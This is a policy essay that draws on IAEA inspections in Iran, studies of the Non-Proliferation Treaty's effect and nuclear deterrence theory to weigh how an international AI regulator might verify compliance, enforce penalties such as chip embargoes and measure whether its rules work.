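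The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity of such uranium within a month. By mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check any of the ten for 17 months. Bloomberg's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the agency also could not locate 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. Nobody outside Iran can rule out that it has moved material into a weapons programme, though none of this proves that it has.

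The Board meanwhile took 15 months to pass its June 2025 finding on to the Security Council. In a joint statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany went through the delays. The Board had held back in June, September and November 2025, and again in March and June 2026, to give Iran more time. It finally voted for the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. (The Arms Control Association dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the IAEA's own report gives 12 June 2025. The Board repeated the finding a year later.)

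The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council brought no new sanctions. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any penalty in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The reversed veto worked, at least formally. The old UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after European governments invoked the procedure, and Russia and China could not stop them. But both countries deny that the sanctions are valid. A voting rule can therefore put a penalty into law without making powerful states apply it.

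### When openness helps an attacker

Inspection may also leave a state less safe, because inspectors would learn things that could help an enemy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and states refuse to do so.

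In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Suppose that each attempt to arm costs *k* and has a chance *p* of success in any period. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the monitor has a chance *t* of noticing it. The deal saves both sides a total of *S* by sparing them an arms race or a war, and the monitor can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. Let *G* be what the new weapon is worth to the cheat, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out a discount for time, the reward can be large enough to prevent secret cheating when

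*[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k.*

States that can arm faster have to be watched more closely. With *k* = 1, *S* = 10 and *G* = 60, the monitor needs at least a 44% chance of noticing an unfinished attempt if the chance of success is 10% per period, and at least a 76% chance if it is 15%.

In the same model, openness has an upper limit, beyond which the monitor learns so much about the other side's defences that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If that limit is 60%, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second, even though a deal there would save both sides money and perhaps prevent a war.

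Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after 1991. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the two world wars, naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count from outside, but Britain resisted the inspections needed to limit other arms because they might expose its weaknesses.

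Iran makes the same complaint. In September its ambassador told the Board that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He argued that treaty law allows a state to suspend an obligation in such circumstances, and pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. In November, just after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran told the IAEA that such information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

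The IAEA answers in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that a state cannot make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. Grossi has also said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, offered to discuss arrangements that respect Iran's security concerns, and suggested that inspectors return gradually. He told Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the Western powers also say there is no technical obstacle to inspecting the damaged sites.

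Legally, the IAEA has a good case. If a threat were enough to suspend inspections, many states with a hostile neighbour could suspend them. But a promise of confidentiality does not remove Iran's reason to worry, because official reports can give its adversaries information without any inspector leaking it. Grossi's report of 27 February 2026 went to the Board and the Security Council, both of which include the United States. It described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 60% uranium. The war began the next day. The report probably changed little, since the agency had seen the traffic in commercial satellite pictures and a war takes more than a day to plan. Still, Iran has come under attack twice within a day or so of an IAEA finding or report.

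The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, argues that transparency is the best protection against attack. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before the June 2025 attacks. This counts against the editorial's argument but does not refute it, because Iran was also refusing to explain the uranium traces and was enriching uranium to 60%, which no other NPT state without nuclear weapons has done.

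For AI, the dilemma would be milder in some places than in others. Large data centres are hard to hide, so declaring their location gives away little. Information about what is inside them is more sensitive, such as how capable the newest models are and how well the owner protects them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be easier where civilian firms own the sites and few other secrets are nearby. A commercial data centre might meet both conditions, but one that also worked for a defence ministry would not. A limit on the number or size of data centres would most resemble a limit on battleships, because rivals could check much of it from outside. A further difficulty, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology.

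The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues could make the dilemma worse. Each member would have to declare its large computing clusters to governments that reserve the right to bomb them if it cheats.

### Did the inspectors fail?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" can point to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, and Iran, whose uranium is missing. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, supports the idea but thinks the bombing of Iran showed its limits. He writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that such a body would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. The IAEA arguably had comparable access and a similar reputation in June 2025. Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about the country.

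Inspectors also had what Brundage calls a "last mile" problem. They could measure large-scale enrichment, but it was much harder to tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. He expects the same problem with AI. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but struggle with the top hundred or thousand. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated AI research. Such a dangerous change could take hours or minutes, whereas the 2015 agreement gave diplomats about a year to react. Brundage admits that the most dangerous activities may take months. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up.

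The reply to the critics is that the inspectors did their job. In North Korea they found the false declaration within months. In Iran they found the uranium traces, reported the growing stockpile every quarter and told the Board when they could no longer verify it. The four Western powers made this argument in September, saying that Grossi's team had done its job and that the Board should do the same. Brundage also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 agreement, which the United States left, had survived.

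This defence is mostly right, with one large exception. Inspectors can raise the alarm only while they have access, and they keep that access only if the state cooperates. If an agency cannot locate enough uranium for ten bombs, it is no longer giving the assurance it was set up to provide, whoever is to blame.

The response to a violation matters as much as the inspection. Suppose that breaking the rules is worth $10 billion to an AI company, that exclusion from foreign markets would cost it $15 billion, and that inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it. If exclusion follows automatically, the expected penalty is $13.5 billion and the company should comply. If governments have only an even chance of agreeing to act, the expected penalty falls to $6.75 billion and cheating pays, even though inspectors are just as likely to catch it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied nuclear, chemical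 and biological agreements, including past violations, and likewise concluded that an AI agreement would need effective enforcement as well as reliable verification.

### Penalties that arrive in time

| Case | First evidence | Board finds non-compliance | Report to the Security Council | New UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran, secret plants | 2002 | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
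| Iran, uranium traces | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 | None by November 2026 |

The fastest of these cases took about four years from the first evidence to sanctions. An AI regulator could not wait that long. The 15 months between the Board's latest finding on Iran and its report to the Council would be enough for four consecutive 100-day training runs. In that time, the number of chips needed to match a run that takes 29,000 today would fall to about 7,300 if training methods improved threefold a year, and to about 1,600 if they improved tenfold a year.

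Members would therefore have to agree on the penalties in advance. Some could take effect within days. If the developer rented its computing power abroad, the host country could cut it off and stop the run. Closing foreign markets would quickly hurt a company that depended on overseas customers. An embargo on new chips would work more slowly. As in the Canadian example, it would threaten only the next model, unless the chips already in use needed a renewable licence.

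Najafi objected that the IAEA had never established that Iran diverted nuclear material. That is true, but diversion is hard to confirm or rule out when inspectors can't enter a site. An AI agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, so that chip deliveries stopped after, say, two weeks without access. Members could still vote to lift the embargo if an attack or an accident had made the visit unsafe, but the state that wanted the exception would have to find the majority. Keeping the embargo in place for states that left the agreement would also make a quick exit less attractive.

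Penalties also have to end when a state complies. Iran kept to the 2015 limits and still lost its sanctions relief in 2018, so its leaders have some reason to doubt that compliance would protect them next time. A chip embargo would be more effective if the exporters could not prolong it for unrelated reasons, such as a trade dispute.

Even well-designed penalties would work better on a company with foreign customers, which has a lot to lose, than on a secret military project, which has no customers and may already have the chips it needs. An embargo would also be a weak threat against the United States, which has the most AI computing power and, with its allies, controls most of the chip supply.

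## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

About 190 states belong to the NPT, and only a handful are known to have cheated. If the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, its main effect was on governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it. Those decisions rarely leave a public trace, so most people start by counting the states that have nuclear weapons.

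In March 1963 President Kennedy said at a news conference that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them at the time. In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Danny Bressler counts just five more today: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build a bomb.

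Many specialists credit the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert Einhorn wrote for Brookings in 2020 that the world of many nuclear states Kennedy warned of would have arrived without the treaty and the inspections and export controls that go with it. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, thinks the treaty and the controls around it prevented a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states.

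But the gap between 25 and nine can't measure the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing a danger, and nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty. Argentina and Brazil stayed out of it until the 1990s and didn't build bombs either, so something besides membership must have restrained them. Security guarantees, deterrence and American sanctions are possible causes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann noted, in a discussion published by the security scholars' forum ISSF, that Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* implies there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without American policies. These causes may well have reinforced one another, but they cannot each have produced the whole gap.

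### Why members look restrained

Comparing members with non-members can make a useless treaty look very effective, because states choose whether to join. This is a problem even though the method seems better than comparing how far nuclear weapons actually spread with an earlier warning.

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, a treaty against nuclear weapons has no effect. Eighty states never wanted a bomb, and they all sign because they lose nothing by signing. Of the 20 that want one, five sign under pressure from allies and 15 stay out. Among those 20, 40% of signatories and 40% of non-signatories start a weapons programme.

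| | Signed | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Never wanted a bomb | 80 | 0 |
| Wanted a bomb | 5 | 15 |
| Started a programme | 2 | 6 |
| Share of all states in the column that started one | 2.4% | 40% |

Programmes are 17 times as common among the states that stayed out of the treaty, although the treaty did nothing. The fair comparison is among the 20 states that wanted a bomb, where the rate is 40% for both members and non-members. Five of those states were members, and two of them started programmes. If the treaty had halved the risk for its members, only one would have. So even a researcher who knew exactly what every government wanted would have to judge the treaty's effect from the behaviour of a single country.

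Researchers do not know what governments wanted. In a follow-up paper for CSIS, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler describes several kinds of treaty member. Some never had any interest in a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, or to get civil nuclear technology, and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In some countries, a later government regretted joining but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. All of them have a reason to claim they never wanted a bomb.

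### Comparing similar states

Fuhrmann, whose earlier study linked civil nuclear assistance to weapons programmes, and Yonatan Lupu made a serious attempt to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their data cover 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to commit to the NPT. They then matched NPT members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

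Bressler reports an estimated 6.65% probability that a state outside the treaty would pursue a bomb in any given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

A single hidden difference between the two groups could explain the whole gap only if it were large. Since 6.65 is 5.8 times 1.14, a rule from epidemiology implies that the hidden trait would have to be at least 5.8 times as common among the non-members and make a state at least 5.8 times as likely to pursue a bomb. Few traits come close, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also showed that only a large bias could reverse their finding.

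A secret wish for nuclear weapons is the obvious exception, because it would easily make a government six times as likely to start a programme. The result therefore depends on how well the matching balanced this wish between the two groups. A state's record on other treaties is a good guide to whether it likes signing treaties, but a weaker guide to whether its generals want a bomb. The study is good evidence that the treaty restrained some states, but the sixfold difference may overstate how much.

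The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. If a state outside the treaty decides not to build nuclear weapons because its rival has joined, the treaty has restrained a non-member, but this reduces the measured difference between members and non-members.

Fuhrmann and Lupu offer two explanations for how the treaty works. The first is that inspections provide information, which makes cheating riskier and reassures each member about the others. The second is domestic pressure from companies that run nuclear power stations, which may push the government to comply so that they keep their access to foreign fuel and equipment. The evidence for the first is stronger. Inspectors' reports on Iran helped to justify sanctions, whereas private companies in most countries have little at stake in the NPT. They might have much more at stake in an AI agreement if breaking it meant losing foreign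 chips or customers.

### Can statistics settle the question?

Fuhrmann and Lupu summarise 13 quantitative studies in a table that Bressler reproduces. Six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The results of the 13 studies are weaker evidence against the treaty than they might appear. So few countries have tried to build a bomb that a study could easily miss a real effect. Governments also hide their programmes, so researchers disagree about when these began and ended, and changing the dates for a few programmes can change a study's conclusion. The studies are also not independent tests, since they mostly examine the same countries over the same decades.

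Bressler thinks that even with perfect dates, the effect of membership may never be separable from the reasons for joining, because nobody can rerun history without the treaty or assign membership at random. He calls this a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. Researchers could separate the two if they found something that pushed certain states into the treaty but had no other influence on whether they pursued a bomb, and Bressler leaves open the possibility that somebody will.

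People often establish causes without an experiment. Doctors showed that smoking causes lung cancer without ordering anyone to smoke. They had far more cases than researchers studying nuclear weapons do, but they also traced how smoke damages the lungs, and researchers can likewise trace how the treaty works. Inspectors find a discrepancy, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports it, and other governments respond with sanctions or threats. In his first essay, Bressler concludes from such episodes that the treaty has at least made proliferation more difficult and easier to stop. He adds that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left three years before its first test, though it had separated plutonium while it was still a member.

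A treaty can also be useful simply because it reveals states' intentions. Kaplow (2015) argues that a state's choices across several nonproliferation agreements reveal something about its preferences, even if none of the agreements changes its behaviour. Other governments then know where to direct their spies and diplomacy. According to a review on the publisher's page, Kaplow's later book finds that the NPT did slow proliferation. It also finds that violators were punished inconsistently, and that the treaty helped some members acquire the means to build a bomb later.

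### South Africa and Australia

Case histories can show what a government wanted, which researchers have to guess in the statistical studies. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, according to Robin Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024). The country began giving them up in late 1989, under President F. W. de Klerk, and signed the NPT in July 1991. In March 1993, de Klerk told parliament for the first time that the weapons had existed.

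The order of events suggests that joining the treaty did not cause South Africa's disarmament. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute de Klerk's decision to domestic and regional causes and to the decline of the Soviet Union, which the apartheid government had long regarded as its enemy. *Sunset over atomic apartheid* also notes that Soviet support, and with it the prospect of nuclear war, was disappearing from southern Africa at the time.

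The treaty still mattered. Möser describes how a small group in Pretoria weighed whether to sign it during talks with the Reagan administration and the IAEA from 1981 to 1988. After 1991, membership also gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that its weapons were gone, because IAEA inspectors could check its nuclear material. Without those inspections, the government would have struggled to convince anyone that it had destroyed bombs it had hidden for a decade.

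South Africa also shows how a simple regression can go wrong. It had a weapons programme while it was outside the treaty and none after it joined, which is the pattern an effective treaty would produce. A statistician relying on that pattern would credit the treaty with a change that happened before South Africa signed. Anyone compiling the data in 1992 would not have known that South Africa had built and dismantled bombs.

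Australia is a better example of the treaty affecting a decision. Broderick (2017), drawing on a study by Jim Walsh, reports that Australia tried to buy nuclear weapons from 1956 to 1963, then sought the ability to make them from 1964 to 1972. The NPT forced officials to take sides. The Department of External Affairs wanted Australia to sign and ratify it, while other agencies favoured an Australian nuclear capability, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australian attitudes to Nuclear weapons* (2013). Australia signed in 1970 but put off ratifying.

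Gough Whitlam, who had long supported arms control, won the Australian election of December 1972, and his government ratified the treaty and abandoned a planned reactor at Jervis Bay. The National Interest's *Revealed* (2015) presents this as the end of the quest for a bomb, which implies that the voters changed the policy and ratification merely followed. But Whitlam's predecessor, William McMahon, had already put the reactor on hold in 1971, largely because of its cost. The treaty probably did not change anyone's mind about the bomb by itself, but it gave one side of an argument inside the government something definite to ask for, and then made the outcome harder for a later government to reverse.

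Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, uses archival records from Australia and Switzerland to argue that states joined the treaty when the nonproliferation regime looked effective, because they did not want to give up the option of building a bomb while others kept it. His statistical tests of membership support this argument, but a state that has already lost interest in a bomb may also find it convenient to call the treaty effective.

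### The treaty in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not accept and said he wanted a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. NPT members that promised not to build a bomb are still bound by that promise, but the expiry weakens the nuclear powers' claim to be keeping their own commitment under the treaty to negotiate toward disarmament.

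In May 2026, the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference, which they hold about every five years. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran refused it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision. He then proposed an agreement only to improve the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

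The previous two conferences had also broken down over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. In November 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reviewed the aftermath of the latest failure in *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026). The review found continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

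Analysts disagree about whether failed review conferences show that the treaty is weakening. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting a single regional dispute take over the conference. BASIC, a British think tank, replies that repeated failure is a sign of a structural problem, because states increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separable.

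Every state has to accept the document, so a single refusal is enough to block it. Diplomats from 130 states took part in 2026. If each delegation had a 1% chance of refusing the text, and they decided independently, all 130 would accept it only 27% of the time.

Even so, agreement used to be more common. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* lists agreed outcomes in 1975, 1985, 1995, 2000 and 2010, or five of the first eight conferences. If the chance of failure had stayed at three in eight, three failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. That figure makes the streak look more surprising than it is, because people notice a streak only after it has happened. Still, members have probably become less willing to agree.

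This does not mean that states have become more willing to build bombs, and past review conferences have been poor predictors of what states did next. The 1990 conference failed, but within five years France, China, South Africa and Argentina had all joined the treaty. The 2000 conference was the only one to agree on a full document without caveats, yet North Korea left the treaty less than three years later, and by 2005 several nuclear powers had disavowed the disarmament steps they had accepted at the conference. *The NPT at 35* (Williams and Wolfsthal, 2005) declared the treaty in crisis.

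Withdrawals and new weapons programmes are better measures. Wan (2026) notes in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that no state has left the treaty since North Korea, but he fears it could fade into irrelevance. There are some signs of this. Only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement in 2026, far fewer than usual (European Leadership Network, *The NPT after New York*). Guterres told the delegates that some governments were openly considering nuclear weapons (The Astana Times, *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York*, 2026).

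Failed conferences could themselves eventually damage the treaty. Kaplow (2022), in *Compliance*, finds that members are more likely to keep their promises when they see few violations by others, and he traces this reasoning in Japan's debates about nuclear weapons. A government that saw three conferences collapse, one of them over Iran's compliance, might start to doubt that its neighbours will stay in the treaty. But the disputes behind the collapses would probably worry it more than the lack of an agreed document.

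### What an AI regulator should record

Researchers have spent decades trying to work out what governments wanted before they signed the NPT. An AI regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by collecting evidence of intentions before its rules took effect.

To judge whether its rules worked, an AI regulator would need to know what states and companies had been planning. If asked, they could exaggerate their plans and later take credit for cutting back, but chip orders, electricity contracts and budgets are harder to fake. If a company had ordered 100,000 chips for a training run and then did a smaller one after the rules took effect, that would be some evidence that the rules had changed its behaviour. The regulator could also require companies to file their reasons for cancelling or shrinking a large run, and keep the filings sealed for a few years to protect commercial secrets. It should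 collect whatever it can about non-members too, since they are the only comparison group.

Thresholds would provide another test. Suppose runs above 10²⁶ FLOP need a licence, and developers do 40 runs just below the limit and only five just above it. If records from before the rule show no such cluster, developers are probably adjusting their plans to the rule. They might be taking more care, or just avoiding having to apply for a licence. The regulator would have to test models from both sides of the limit to find out which.

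Data centre inspections would allow a randomised experiment, which Bressler could not have for the NPT. A new inspectorate would not have enough staff to visit every data centre in its first year, so it could choose half of them at random. Suppose it visits 100 of 200 sites, then checks all 200 in the second year and finds breaches at six of the sites it had already visited and 15 of the others. Because the owners had no say in which sites the inspectors visited first, the difference would be reasonable evidence that inspections prevent breaches.

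Such an experiment would measure how inspection affects data centres, but not how joining affects states, because states would still choose whether to join. It would also work only for breaches that inspectors can find. Because only a few companies train frontier models, one company's change of plan could alter the results for the whole group, as a single country could in the invented table. The regulator would learn more by comparing hundreds of data centres and training runs than by counting its members.

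## Whether deterrence explains nuclear restraint and could stand in for an AI regulator

Many people credit deterrence, not the NPT, with states' restraint over nuclear weapons. They may mean that fear of retaliation has stopped nuclear powers from using their bombs on each other, or that strong states have kept the number of nuclear powers low by threatening some countries and protecting others. A person can accept one claim and reject the other. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist best known for defending the first, thought that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer.

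### Has fear of retaliation kept the peace?

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, began by noting that the great powers had gone 35 years without a general war, compared with only about 21 years between the two world wars. He gave part of the credit to the dominance of the two superpowers, each of which knew exactly where its main danger lay, and the rest to nuclear weapons.

His argument depends on a distinction between defence and deterrence. Defence, such as a line of forts, discourages an attack because the attacker would probably lose. Deterrence works even on an attacker who could win, by threatening a punishment that would outweigh the gains of victory. The defender therefore needs weapons that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, which strategists call a second-strike force.

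Before 1945, leaders often went to war because they misjudged how it would end. Britain and France expected an easy win when they blundered into the Crimean War, and in 1941 Japan hoped that the United States would tire of fighting after a year or two. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons made such mistakes much less likely, because a leader who might lose cities does not need to know whether it would be two or ten to decide against attacking. The threat of retaliation is also easy to believe, since a country usually cares more about its own territory than an invader does. Waltz saw no reason why deterrence should work only for rich or stable countries.

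He later debated the question with Scott Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan accepts that leaders mean to act rationally but doubts that their armed forces will reliably do what the leaders want. Stable deterrence requires that nobody attacks a rival that is still building its first bombs, that both sides' weapons can survive an attack, and that no weapon goes off by accident or without orders. Sagan thinks military organisations may fail on every count unless civilians supervise them closely.

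His evidence includes a US Navy operation in the early 1970s that tapped an undersea cable carrying messages about the patrols of Soviet missile submarines. The Navy found the cable easily because the Soviets had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. With the intercepted messages, American submarines could follow the missile submarines, which were supposed to be Moscow's safest weapons.

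The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 provides more alarming examples. The US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California and then launched the tenth on a scheduled test, without anyone considering how this might look to Soviet intelligence. Officers in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own authority. On 28 October the American air defence command received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a tape of a simulated attack.

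Safety measures can also create new dangers. The United States kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that commanders could tell a broken radio link from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, commanders would have seen what looked like proof of an attack. A B-52 on this patrol did crash near the base in January 1968, but there was no nuclear explosion.

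Sagan considers the United States a hard test of his theory because its armed forces are professional and under firm civilian control. He expects more accidents in countries with less money and weaker control. UN inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War concluded that the weapon would always have been on the verge of going off.

The long peace does not settle the argument. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the world would have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 5% a year, the chance would have been only 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1%, which would make a war more likely than not over the next century. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Waltz has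 to be right every time and Sagan only once.

Fear of retaliation does not fully explain nuclear restraint. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although their opponents had none. Many scholars attribute this to a taboo against nuclear use, though each superpower also had to consider how the other might respond. Nuclear-armed neighbours sometimes fight, as India and Pakistan did in 1999. That war stayed limited, perhaps because of deterrence, luck or both.

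The NPT limits who may have nuclear weapons but doesn't govern how their owners use them, so it has little to do with why nuclear powers have not fought a nuclear war. Even if Waltz is entirely right that deterrence explains this, the treaty may still have reduced the number of nuclear powers.

### Protection and pressure

Waltz listed doubt about an ally among the reasons a country might want a bomb. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, Western Europeans began to wonder whether the United States would risk those cities to defend Europe. Britain kept its nuclear force because of these doubts, and they were France's strongest reason to build one.

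The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state gets nuclear weapons only if it is both willing and able. It is willing if it faces a serious threat that no reliable ally protects it against. It is able if its enemies cannot destroy the programme in time, or dare not try, because the state is strong or has a strong protector. Weak states without an ally therefore have the most reason to want a bomb but the least chance of finishing one.

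A protector can restrain its ally from building nuclear weapons by promising more help or by threatening to leave. The threat works best on a weak ally, which would have to face its enemies alone before it had a weapon. A strong ally might build one anyway, so the protector has to reassure it.

South Korea fits this theory well. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops over the objections of President Park Chung-hee, who soon began a secret weapons programme. American threats and promises persuaded him to give up the French plutonium plant in 1976. South Korea had ratified the NPT in 1975, while the weapons work was continuing.

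Taiwan also kept working towards a bomb after it ratified the treaty in 1970. China, its powerful enemy, had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and the United States, its ally, was moving closer to China. American officials pressed Taiwan to stop its plutonium work in the 1970s, after IAEA inspections added to their suspicions. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who was secretly working for the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel. American pressure ended the programme, but information from inspectors and a spy helped the United States know when to apply it.

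Other cases fit less well. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Potter describes, found little connection between how reliable the American guarantee to Japan seemed and how interested Japan was in nuclear weapons. American or Soviet commitments did not stop North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan from seeking a bomb, and Egypt, Argentina and Brazil abandoned their nuclear ambitions without any guarantee. The few statistical studies Potter reviewed mostly supported Solingen's findings.

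Debs and Monteiro's theory can accommodate many of these cases. None of the four countries that sought a bomb had a fully reliable promise that a superpower would defend it, and Argentina and Brazil faced no enemy dangerous enough to justify building a bomb. But this defence works only if researchers can judge a guarantee's reliability in advance, for example by the number of foreign troops stationed in the country. If they call a guarantee unreliable because the ally later tried to build a bomb, no case could count against the theory.

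The NPT seems to matter most after a weapons programme has started. Potter reports a study by Philipp Bleek which found that signing the treaty made no difference to whether a state began a programme, but that members that began one were less likely to finish it. This pattern makes sense if inspections help expose the work and strong states then apply pressure. It also makes it a mistake to treat deterrence and the treaty as alternatives, particularly since the superpowers used the treaty to coordinate their pressure.

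Neither threats nor guarantees fully explain why so few newly independent countries tried to build a bomb. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose research Potter also describes, found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They attribute this partly to a 1961 UN resolution calling for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, after which new states came to regard not having them as normal. Another likely reason is that many of these states could not have afforded a weapons programme.

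### What happened to Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Potter found that the NPT was only a secondary influence on Ukraine's decision to give them up. Ukraine's leaders were mainly worried about economic collapse and a movement for independence in Crimea, and nuclear weapons would have helped with neither. They also knew that they would lose foreign money and technology if they kept the warheads.

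In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day. The memorandum's assurances were weaker than a security guarantee and committed nobody to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Supporters of deterrence can reasonably point out that Russia has not invaded any NATO member, all of which have an American guarantee. Whether Ukraine would have been safer with the warheads is less clear. It would have had to gain control of them and maintain them while short of money and under pressure from Moscow and Washington. During that time it would have been in the position that Debs and Monteiro consider most dangerous, with a strong enemy, no ally and no usable bomb.

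Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 and later broke it, buying centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Muammar Gaddafi renounced his nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. He wanted an end to sanctions, the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein, and Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October. Threats and rewards explain his decision much better than the treaty does, although IAEA inspectors then helped verify that he kept his word. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against him, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

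A threat deters only if the other side believes that complying will keep it safe. Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons and Libya gave up a weapons programme, and each was later attacked by a country that had negotiated its deal. Any government deciding whether to give up a lead in AI will know this history.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

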